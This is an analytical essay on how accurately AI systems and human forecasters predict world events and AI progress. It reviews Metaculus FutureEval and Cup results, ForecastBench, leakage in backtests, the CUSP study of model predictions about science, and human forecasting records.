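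Progress comes from thousands of experiments, so some of the uncertainty about single experiments would cancel out. If 100 predictions are each off by about 1 standard deviation, and the errors are independent, their average is off by only about 0.1 standard deviations. But if every prediction is also too high by 0.3, averaging does not reduce that error. Such shared errors are likely, since all the predictions come from the same model and training data. They are also hard to correct for the 2030s, because what helped most in these studies was a record of similar experiments, and no such record exists yet for the 2030s.

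The research projects in Jaffe and Sherburn's test were also small. Each had one graphics processor for up to 40 hours and a quick, reliable way to score the result. Companies train their largest models on far more hardware, and a single run can take months. Outsiders can check few predictions about such runs, so it isn't clear how well models would predict results at that scale.

Skill at predicting experiments could still affect timelines by speeding up AI research. A company that can skip more of the experiments that would fail gets more progress from the same computing power. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their measure of how fast models are improving at designing experiments into an existing forecasting model, its median date for AI that far surpasses people moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast, and it assumes that progress on their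 small tasks carries over to the largest AI projects.

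## How well do AI systems forecast events in general?

AI timelines depend partly on world events, such as new laws and company decisions. Until mid-2025, the best AI systems were clearly worse than the best people at forecasting such events. By late 2026, the two were too close to tell apart on questions that resolve within a few months. This applies to forecasting systems with search and plenty of computing time. Models on their own do much worse.

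### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, a website where people publish probabilities for future events, runs a benchmark called FutureEval (Metaculus, 2026). Its tournaments, which began in 2024 under another name, compare AI systems (bots) with professional forecasters (Pros). Metaculus picks the Pros for their record on the site.

In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus asked 173 bots 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half, without access to the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the other 198 questions, so that luck on the shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median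 for yes-or-no questions.

The bot team's score on a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what happened. If the Pros gave it 80% and the bots 60%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.8), or about −29. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well. The third column of the table converts each round's average score into the probability that the bots would have given to an outcome the Pros gave 70%, if the bots had received that average score on the question.

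| Round | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 70% | Statistically clear win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 63% | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64% | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 59% | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 57% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% | No |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on 1 December. The figure's p-value is 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 93.5% of the time. This doesn't prove they are equally good. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from a Pro lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37, so a modest advantage for either side could have gone undetected.

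The bots did not improve over the first four rounds, and their worst result came in the fourth. Metaculus has no comparison with Pros for the second half of 2025, so it isn't clear whether the bots improved suddenly or gradually. They improved faster than Metaculus's February 2026 projection might have suggested, which had AI passing the Pros in mid-2027. But that projection extended a trend for single models with a standard prompt, while the team that nearly matched the Pros consisted of the ten best purpose-built systems.

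The best individual forecasters were still human. In spring, Pros would have taken nine of the top ten places on a joint leaderboard. In summer they took six, including the top four. The average bot was much worse than the best ones. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots in the summer round scored −12.08 against the Pros, close to what the top ten bots scored in 2024.

The software around the models seems to account for part of the improvement. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which search the news, run a prompt of about 30 lines five times and combine the answers. The best bot came second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. In a synthesis of eleven analyses by Metaculus, the top five purpose-built systems in autumn 2025 beat simple bots by 5 to 11 points a question. At the rate models were improving, a gain of that size would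 take about nine months.

According to its developer, the spring winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several research processes in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question, and combines forecasts from repeated runs. It is unclear which of these steps help. Metaculus surveyed bot developers and tested 33 features of their bots, but none had a statistically significant relation to performance after correction for the number of tests.

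### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest that people and bots can enter together. In June 2025, the best bot came 25th. That summer, a system from the British startup Mantic came eighth of 549, the first bot to reach the top ten, according to a press report reposted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). A system from another company, Preseen, came third in spring 2026. On 5 September 2026, a bot won the Cup for the first time, and other bots came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

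First place is impressive, but the field was weaker than its size suggests. Most entrants are amateurs, and many answer only a few questions. In summer 2025, one of Metaculus's simple bots came 37th of 551 entrants, in the top 7%. It also came 37th among the 51 entrants who had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, which is well below the middle.

The scoring also favours software. Points go to entrants whose forecasts stay closest to the truth for longest, so frequent updates help, and a bot can check the news all night. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a newsletter post by a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls the Cup placings "more like exhibition results". A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He changed his mind partly because thorough research mattered more than he had thought. For one question,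 Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A person could also have found and translated those documents, but probably wouldn't have had time to do that for every question.

### How ForecastBench works

The claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. The institute runs ForecastBench and adds new questions in rounds.

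Each round has 500 questions, half dataset questions and half market questions. Software generates the dataset questions from regularly updated sources, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. One example is whether a share price will be higher in a month than it is now. Market questions come from four forecasting sites, including Metaculus and Polymarket, and cover events such as elections and sports results. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill, because many concern one-off events that require judgement. Doing well on dataset questions depends mostly on looking up data and calculating base rates, which suits language models.

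The superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions, so their raw Brier scores aren't comparable. On market questions, ForecastBench corrects for this by subtracting the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, used the benchmark's public data and code to reconstruct this calculation for the 39 superforecasters, who made their forecasts in July 2024. On the 57 of their market questions that had resolved, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. A negative score means they did better than the market.

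In October 2025, the best model, GPT-4.5, had an overall Brier score of 0.101 on the benchmark, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. The institute's trend line at the time projected that AI systems would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, and by July, 17 entries ranked above them in preliminary results. Also in July, a system from the company Cassi AI became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, combines several models' forecasts and has another model produce the final probability.

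Cassi's adjusted market score in August was −0.0220, slightly better than the superforecasters' −0.0173. But the 95% intervals, −0.0403 to −0.0055 for Cassi and −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters, overlap almost entirely. For the benchmark as a whole, the institute calculated that a gap like the one between Cassi and the superforecasters would arise by chance 41% of the time if they were equally accurate. It described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better. That reading is reasonable, but 57 questions may be too few to reveal a real difference.

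### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment disputed the claim a week later in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the institute had compared improving AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from two years earlier. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although trials have found that teams do better than individuals.

The age of the superforecasters' forecasts matters less than it seems, because ForecastBench compares the superforecasters with the 2024 market and the AI systems with the market of their own time. This is fair as long as the market is equally hard to beat in both periods, but nobody can be sure that it is. If AI traders have made prices more accurate since 2024, for example, today's systems face a harder test than the superforecasters did. The mix of questions could also matter, because forecasters tend to do better against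 the market when the price is near 50%. However, when Dominus corrected for the mix, the superforecasters' score changed only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

FutureEval addresses the objection about teamwork more directly. Its Pro forecasts were recent, and the Pros could discuss each question. They answered the same questions as the bots and led by only 0.26 points in summer 2026. Good Judgment supported its position by quoting a Metaculus statement that Pros had led every quarterly contest "by a large margin", but that statement described the four rounds up to mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. This should replace the old baseline, although Good Judgment expects the round to repeat the other flaws.

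Good Judgment's complaint about the questions is harder to answer. The institute's examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters can rely heavily on sports and climate data for both, so these questions may not test judgement about novel events any better than dataset questions do. Decision-makers often need forecasts about situations with little data, and a lead on questions like these is weak evidence of how well a forecaster would do in those situations.

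### Forecasting with the market price in view

For market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. A system can therefore score well by copying the market's forecast. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

Dominus calculated how much the price contributes to scores. The leaderboard converts scores to an index on which higher is better and always answering 50% would score 50. The benchmark's own baseline models, which have no tools, scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, slightly better than these models did when they were given it. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than the unchanged price.

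Dominus also tested whether each of 527 entries was reliably better or worse than the market. With so many tests, a few entries will seem to beat the market by luck. After a correction for this, 442 entries were reliably worse than the market and none was reliably better. Without the correction, only Cassi and the superforecasters beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. The market price used in these tests was somewhat harder to beat than the one in the prompt, because ForecastBench uses the price on the day the forecast is due, which reflects ten more days of news.

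Dominus considers it fair to quote the uncorrected figures for the superforecasters and Cassi because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human reference from the start, but less convincing for Cassi. The institute singled out Cassi because it had scored well, and many of the same questions presumably also counted in the August test.

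The market price doesn't undermine the comparison with people, because the superforecasters had it too. One of them wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. But matching superforecasters on these questions means matching their ability to add a little to a price that already contains most of the available information. Half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so there is often little to add.

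The Financial Times compared how well an AI system, the market and superforecasters predicted American interest-rate decisions, according to a summary by Good Judgment. The AI system matched the market, and its written reasons showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment reports that its superforecasters consistently beat the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. The cut happened, so they scored better. But a forecast of 100% always scores best when the event happens, and one meeting can't show whether such confidence was justified.

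Trading profits are some evidence that AI systems do more than copy market prices, since a trader who agrees with every price has no reason to bet. The company FutureSearch reported a 6% gain since June on $100,000 that its AI had traded on Kalshi, a prediction market. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) takes profits like these as a sign that AI has overtaken people at forecasting. However, developers who lost money have less reason to talk about it, and it is hard to tell how much of the success was luck without knowing how many tried.

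### Tests on past events

Several earlier claims that AI had matched expert forecasters relied on backtests, in which a system forecasts past events whose outcomes it isn't supposed to know. Backtests are fast and cheap, and a developer can repeat the same questions after every change to the system. Their weakness is leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the system.

One of the spring 2026 FutureEval questions was whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026. The answer turned out to be yes. Suppose a researcher gives this question to a system in autumn 2026 and tells it that the date is 1 February. The answer can leak in several ways:

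- The model's training data may run past 1 May and include reports of the designation.
- A search limited to pages from before February may return an article first published in January and updated in May.
- The search engine may have the wrong date for a page, so a later report passes the filter.

A system with access to an event's outcome might give the event a 97% probability, which the researcher then mistakes for forecasting skill. Telling the model to ignore the outcome doesn't solve the problem. Metaculus cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers instructed models to forecast as if the outcomes were unknown.

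A small amount of leakage can change the result of a close comparison. According to Metaculus, a system called the AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, compared with 0.111 for the median superforecaster. If a forecaster who would otherwise score 0.111 learned the answers to 2.7% of the questions, its score would fall to 0.111 × 0.973 = 0.108. The system's developers found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. The lead is too small to rule out leakage as the cause, but the leaks don't show that it was, because one question can involve many search results and not every leak gives away the answer.

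In another backtest, on 177 Metaculus questions, a language model had a Brier score of 0.0934, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. The researchers had adjusted the model's probabilities with a calibration formula but hadn't adjusted the crowd's. Before the adjustment, the model scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. According to Metaculus, an informal check on different questions didn't reproduce the backtest's result.

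Live questions avoid leakage because no web page or training data can contain an outcome that hasn't happened yet. But researchers have to wait for the results, and live tests are often small. The AIA Forecaster's developers tested it on 64 live questions and couldn't distinguish its accuracy from the market's. The best evidence for near-parity in 2026 comes from FutureEval and ForecastBench, which both use live questions.

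### Results on AI questions

None of this shows how well the systems do on questions about AI. Artificial intelligence is one of 17 categories in FutureEval, but Metaculus reported its spring 2026 scores by question type, not by topic. The bot team did best on numeric questions, beating the Pros by 3.47 points, but lost to them by 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions. Metaculus warns against reading much into these figures because the samples are small.

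A breakdown by topic would be even less reliable, because the 99 questions that both bots and Pros answered come to about six per category. The margin of error was plus or minus 3.6 points with all 99 questions and would be about 15 points with six. At that margin, a lead nearly as large as most of the Pros' leads in 2024 and 2025 could be due to chance.

Questions about AI companies also aren't necessarily about what AI can do. Two of Metaculus's examples are whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March and whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk. A system could forecast both well from financial and political news without knowing anything about the next models. Evidence about how well AI systems forecast AI capabilities has to come from studies with questions about those capabilities.

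### Beyond a few months

FutureEval's spring questions all resolved between January and May 2026, and the Metaculus Cup lasts about four months. Forecasting generally gets harder as the deadline moves further away, but forecasters can lose accuracy at different rates. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Two forecasters who are equally accurate at four months may therefore differ at four years. A forecaster at Mantic, quoted in Hindustan Times, thinks people still have an advantage over periods of years, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

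Short deadlines also favor forecasters that expect little change, which could be a mistake over longer periods. In spring 2026, 67% of FutureEval's yes-or-no questions resolved to No. The prompt for Metaculus's simple bots tells the model that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible advice for a question that closes soon. But if AI time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will double 15 times in five years, growing by a factor of more than 30,000. A system that had learned to expect little change would be badly wrong on a five-year forecast, even if it did well on a four-month one.

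People already use forecasting systems for questions that may take decades to settle, although no system has a scored record on such questions. For example, Alexander tried FutureSearch's system on a new project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold.

Conditional questions are another gap, and they matter for AI because much depends on what companies and governments do. An example is "If a law limits the size of training runs by 2028, will AI be able to do a month of programming by 2030?" Researchers can score the answer only if the law passes. If each condition has a one-in-ten chance of being met, they will be able to score only about 10 of every 100 conditional forecasts.

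Users usually want to know what difference the law would make, and even a scored conditional forecast may not show this. Suppose legislators would pass the law only if AI progress became alarmingly fast. AI could then be more likely to handle month-long programming tasks by 2030 if the law passes than if it doesn't, even though the law slows progress. A user could misread an accurate forecast of this pattern as evidence that the law speeds up AI progress.

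The records also give little evidence that a model forecasts well without search or other aids. On market questions, ForecastBench's baseline models did barely better than always answering 50% when they weren't given the market price. Removing search from the AIA Forecaster in a live test made its Brier score 3.6 times worse. An ordinary chatbot with web search is closer to Metaculus's simple bots, the best of which came 18th of 173 in spring 2026. But those bots were told to consider the time remaining and how each outcome could come about, and they combined five forecasts for each answer. A user who asks a chatbot for a date usually gets a single forecast, made without those instructions.

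## How accurate have AI forecasts of AI progress been?

Language models have mostly predicted that AI advances would come later than they did, as have most people, including superforecasters. But the evidence about models is thin and comes mostly from one study, and part of the lateness it found is due to how the researchers chose their questions. AI systems now match superforecasters on general questions, but that may matter less for forecasting AI, because AI progress has repeatedly surprised superforecasters.

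### A test built from published results

Wu and colleagues built a test called CUSP from 4,760 scientific results that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 1,141 were in AI, drawn from widely read papers and records of benchmark scores. The other fields included biology, medicine, physics and chemistry. Software turned each result into up to four kinds of question:

- Whether a method will achieve the result by a given month. Many results also had an altered version, with a higher threshold or an extra condition, and the correct answer to that version was no.
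- How it will happen, with four technical approaches to choose from.
- What method could solve the problem, in the model's own words. Another language model graded these proposals from 0 to 10.
- When the result will become public, as a month and year.

This gave 17,429 questions, which the researchers put to six models. The table shows the models' scores on results from after their training cutoffs. Random guessing would score 50% on the "whether" questions and 25% on the "how" questions.

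| Model | Cutoff | Whether | How | Proposal | Median date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 49% | 79% | 5.0 | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 53% | 70% | 4.0 | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 48% | 59% | 4.2 | 10 months late |
| gpt-oss-20b | June 2024 | 53% | 47% | 3.9 | 12 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | 45% | 43% | 3.5 | 4 months late |
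| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 52% | 53% | 3.3 | 26 months late |

On yes-or-no questions, the models mostly favored one answer regardless of whether the claim was true. Llama 3.3 answered "yes" to 93% of the true claims and 91% of the altered ones, while gpt-oss-20b answered "no" to about 80% of each. The correct answer was "no" for 57% of the questions, so always answering "no" would have beaten all six models. The models were also overconfident. GPT-5.4's average stated confidence on these questions was 70%, but it was right about half the time.

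### Why the yes-or-no scores are hard to interpret

The questions themselves may partly explain a score near 50%, so such a score doesn't prove that the models can't tell which advances will happen. On a sample of 500 results, Wu and colleagues also tested models with unrestricted web search, which let them find the published papers. GPT-5.4 evidently found many of them, because its answers about dates became far more accurate. But it still got only 55% of yes-or-no questions right when the results came from after its cutoff. Its Brier score was 0.016 on the true claims, which is almost perfect, and 0.518 on the altered ones, which is worse than always answering 50%.

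The label "no" on an altered claim means only that the paper's abstract doesn't support it. For example, one paper reported that interactions between metal atoms dominate in certain catalysts, and the altered question restricted this to particles smaller than 2 nanometres. GPT-5.4 found the paper and answered yes, which the test marks as an error, although the finding could well hold for particles of that size. So the yes-or-no questions partly test whether a model notices an invented condition, which has little to do with forecasting.

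Benchmark questions have clearer answers because a system either reaches a score or doesn't. The six models averaged 64% on the small group of these questions, though some of that may be luck because the study lists only the best and worst subfields. The models could also be too optimistic on these questions. For example, GPT-5.4 wrongly predicted that a system would reach 90% on a code-editing test called Aider Polyglot by June 2025. It had found that the best scores were about 85% and reasoned that progress was fast.

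People did better than GPT-4o on 100 of the AI results, when both had the same search results from before the events:

| | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whether | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| How | 67.0% | 40.0% |
| When (date score) | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The date score is e^(−0.1d), where d is the error in months, so a forecast of the exact month scores 1 and one that is a year off scores about 0.3. A forecaster who was always 4.3 months off would score 0.65, and one who was always 6.2 months off would score 0.54.

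The comparison favours the people in two ways. They answered after many of the events had happened, and half-remembered headlines could still have influenced their guesses, even though the researchers told them to skip any result they recognised. They were also compared with GPT-4o, which had the oldest training data of any model in the study. The 73% result shows that people with some background could answer many of the yes-or-no questions, so the altered claims can't be hopelessly ambiguous. But people might not beat GPT-5.4 or a forecasting system from late 2026.

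### Plausible methods and the methods that worked

All six models beat random guessing at choosing the approach that later worked. GPT-5.4 answered 82% of the questions about AI results correctly, and its stated confidence on these questions was close to its accuracy. The format may have made the questions easier, since the correct option came from a real paper and a language model had invented the other three.

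The models did much worse when they had no options to choose from. Graders scored each written proposal partly on feasibility and partly on how closely it matched what the scientists later did. Feasibility scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.0 out of 10, but the highest matching score was 3.3, from GPT-5.4. Newer models improved mainly in detail. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the score for specific technical content rose from 2.9 to 6.2, while the matching score rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. Readers who judged the proposals by their detail would therefore have overestimated how much the predictions improved.

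A forecast can match the published solution poorly and still be good, because most problems have several workable solutions and scientists happen to publish one of them first. The grading was also rough, with a correlation of only 0.34 between the grading model's scores and people's scores on the 60 answers that both graded.

Wu and colleagues then asked whether the models lacked knowledge or failed to use it. They compared answers given without search, with search limited to material from before the model's cutoff, and with unrestricted search. They call the gain from limited search the knowledge gap, and the further gain from unrestricted search the forecasting gap. GPT-5.4's dates for later results scored 0.24, 0.31 and 0.75 in the three conditions, so the knowledge gap was 0.07 and the forecasting gap was 0.44.

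The name "forecasting gap" is misleading because a model with unrestricted search can look up the publication date, so even an ideal forecaster would do worse. The knowledge gap is more useful, and it was small for results from after the cutoff, where limited search changed the yes-or-no accuracy of the three models in this comparison by −4, +1 and +1 percentage points. The study describes extra knowledge as consistently helpful, but the large gains came on results from before the cutoff, where a limited search could return the paper itself. Reading more old papers would probably not have made these models much better at forecasting new ones.

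### Are the dates really too late?

All six models gave dates that were too late, by a median of 4 to 26 months. Wu and colleagues conclude that models systematically expect science to move more slowly than it does. However, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have looked late on this test.

Suppose 100 advances will arrive over the next five years, 20 each year. A forecaster knows this but not the order, so the best single forecast for each advance is the middle of the period, two and a half years away. After one year, a researcher compares this forecast with the advances that have happened. Those 20 took six months on average, so the forecast was too late for every one of them, by an average of two years. The other 80 advances would balance this error, but the researcher can't include them because they haven't happened yet.

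GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025 and CUSP's collection of results ended in March 2026, so every result after the cutoff came within about seven months of it. A predicted date for one of these results could be at most about seven months too early, but it could be years too late.

The study's baseline for dates has a related flaw. It always predicts the average date of the results in the test, which no forecaster could have known because it depends on when the researchers stopped collecting. On GPT-5.4's questions, the baseline scored 0.857, compared with the model's 0.270. Anyone who knew that every result fell within the same seven months could pick a date near the middle and be at most about three months off.

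Llama 3.3's small error of four months is probably a similar accident. Many of its answers clustered around mid-2025 regardless of the question, and mid-2025 happened to be close to the middle of the collection's dates.

The models predicted the dates of AI results more accurately than those of results in any other named field. Their average date score was 0.46 in AI, 0.29 in medicine and 0.19 in chemistry. They would get the same scores if every forecast in a field were off by the same amount, about 8 months in AI, 13 in medicine and 17 in chemistry. Selection may explain some of this advantage. In a slow field, a sensible forecaster gives later dates, and the few results that arrive early make those dates look worse.

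Some faults in the dates don't come from selection. DeepSeek R1 was 70% confident that a model below a certain size would reach high scores on three benchmarks by August 2025, but when asked when this would happen, it answered July 2026. If something is 70% likely by August 2025, the median estimate of its date can't be eleven months later. The two answers contradict each other regardless of what happened, and a user who asked only one of the questions wouldn't notice.

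### Questions that were open when the models answered

Wu and colleagues also asked the models about events that hadn't happened yet. One question concerned OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI systems carry out tasks on a computer. Given that the best score in April 2026 was 79.6%, the models had to predict when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May 2026, earlier than every model had predicted.

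This is better evidence that the models' predicted dates are too late, since nobody chose the question for having come true. But it is only one question, and some selection remains because questions of this kind are resolved sooner when progress is fast. If the score had stalled until 2028, the question would still be open and couldn't count in the models' favour.

A simple trend line would have been quite accurate. Epoch AI gives the best OSWorld score at the end of 2025 as 72.6%. If the two versions of the test are comparable, scores had been rising by about 1.75 points a month. At that rate they would have reached 83% in June 2026, a month later than they actually did.

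The models also predicted the best future scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects. The record without tools was 56.8% in April 2026. They forecast 59% to 68% for October 2026 and 62% to 74% for October 2027. The study came too early to score these forecasts, but they can be compared with the earlier trend. The study also reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6% in June 2025, so scores rose by 35 points in ten months. If they kept rising at the same pace along an S-shaped curve, they would reach about 77% in October 2026 and 96% a year later.

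All six models therefore predicted a sharp slowdown. They may be right, because a curve through two points is only a rough guide to future scores, and mistakes in a test's answer key can keep scores below 100%. Still, these forecasts are strong claims that the recent trend will break, even though they look cautious.

Two of the models also predicted that a record score would fall, which can't happen unless somebody corrects the test. DeepSeek R1 predicted a record of 64% for April 2027 and 62% for October 2027. For the version of the exam with tools, gpt-oss-20b predicted 75% for October 2026 and 73% six months later. The forecasts for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, will provide little evidence of skill even if they are right, because the record was already 94.6% and every forecast for October 2027 lay between 96% and 98%.

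### What people predicted

If people had forecast AI progress well, the models' errors would point to a fault in the models. People's record is not good either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, climate, weapons and disease. By mid-2025, AI had reached four milestones that both groups had thought unlikely:

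| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60, but the actual figure was 0.01. Across all 38 questions that had settled, individual participants were no more accurate than two simple programs, one that assumed no change and one that continued the existing trend.

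More recent forecasts, from people who follow AI closely, were more balanced. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter, made predictions for the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 88% | 80.9% |
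| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too high and three were too low. The respondents were not typical, since half of them expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030. But those with such early timelines forecast the year's results no better than those with later ones, so a person's timeline is weak evidence of how well they can predict next year's scores.

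In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and experts somewhat less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and advances they expected within six months typically took six to 18. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself had forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, but it was 94% by September.

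Todd gives two reasons for his errors. After progress sped up in 2024, he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread steady exponential growth. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 10% to 20% takes no longer than going from 2% to 4%. He reports that his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes around the end of 2025.

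The selection problem affects this scoring too. Todd published it in October, but many of the forecasts were for the end of December. A forecast of 32% can prove too low in September, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until the year ends. Errors found by October are therefore more likely to be underestimates than those found by January. Todd allows for this in one case, saying that his forecast of $225 billion in revenue may turn out too high. He also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output yet.

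Nobody can score forecasts for the 2040s yet, but how forecasters revise them is some evidence of their accuracy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by people, compares two expert surveys taken a year apart. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Well-calibrated forecasters should move their dates later about as often as earlier, so repeated moves to earlier dates suggest that the original dates were too late. How much too late is uncertain, because rewording the question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

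### Has AI solved a Millennium Problem?

Scott Alexander reports on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Alexander cites the forecast as an example of forecasters failing to predict AI progress.

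Weeks later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an internal system's proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets software check every logical step. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI had set the system to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems on 1 September, and one of its researchers said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

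It is less clear whether the forecast has formally resolved. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved but noted controversy. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper. But Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. A later OpenAI result on a problem from particle physics covers only the first half of another Millennium Problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

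Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the proof, but the same paper's *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that nobody outside the team has confirmed that the statement in the code is the Riemann hypothesis. The second article also reports that one Oxford mathematician was 98 or 99% certain that the proof is correct.

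Alexander doesn't give the rule for settling the forecast. If it requires an accepted proof by an AI system, the answer is probably yes. If it requires the Clay prize, the answer for 2026 will almost certainly be no, since Todd expects formal validation could take several years and OpenAI has said it won't claim the money. If the AI must have produced the proof alone, Alpöge's result may not count, because he chose the approach and steered the work.

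The forecast therefore seems substantively wrong, but it's unclear whether it has resolved. Even a clear miss would prove little by itself, and other forecasts about the same kind of event were further off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in which the median date for AI to solve such a problem was about 2054.

### One large miss or the wrong method?

Alexander considers two explanations for these errors. The first is that forecasters have been unlucky once. AI abilities rise together, so if progress is faster than expected, every forecast about it is wrong at the same time, and 20 missed forecasts may amount to one mistake. If the four AI milestones in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening (0.023 × 0.072 × 0.093 × 0.201). If one general advance would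 bring all four, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, and even a good forecaster will have a few misses that bad.

The second explanation is that superforecasters' usual method fails for AI. They normally start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little for the case at hand. People who reasoned from a big idea may have done better, in this case the idea that AI improves predictably as developers use more computing power and data.

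Repeated misses are evidence against the bad-luck explanation. Forecasters in 2022 may have been unlucky once, but those in 2025 and 2026 knew about that and many still predicted too little progress. However, all these forecasts cover the same few years of fast progress, so they aren't independent. If progress slowed enough to fall short of current forecasts, that would be the clearest evidence for bad luck.

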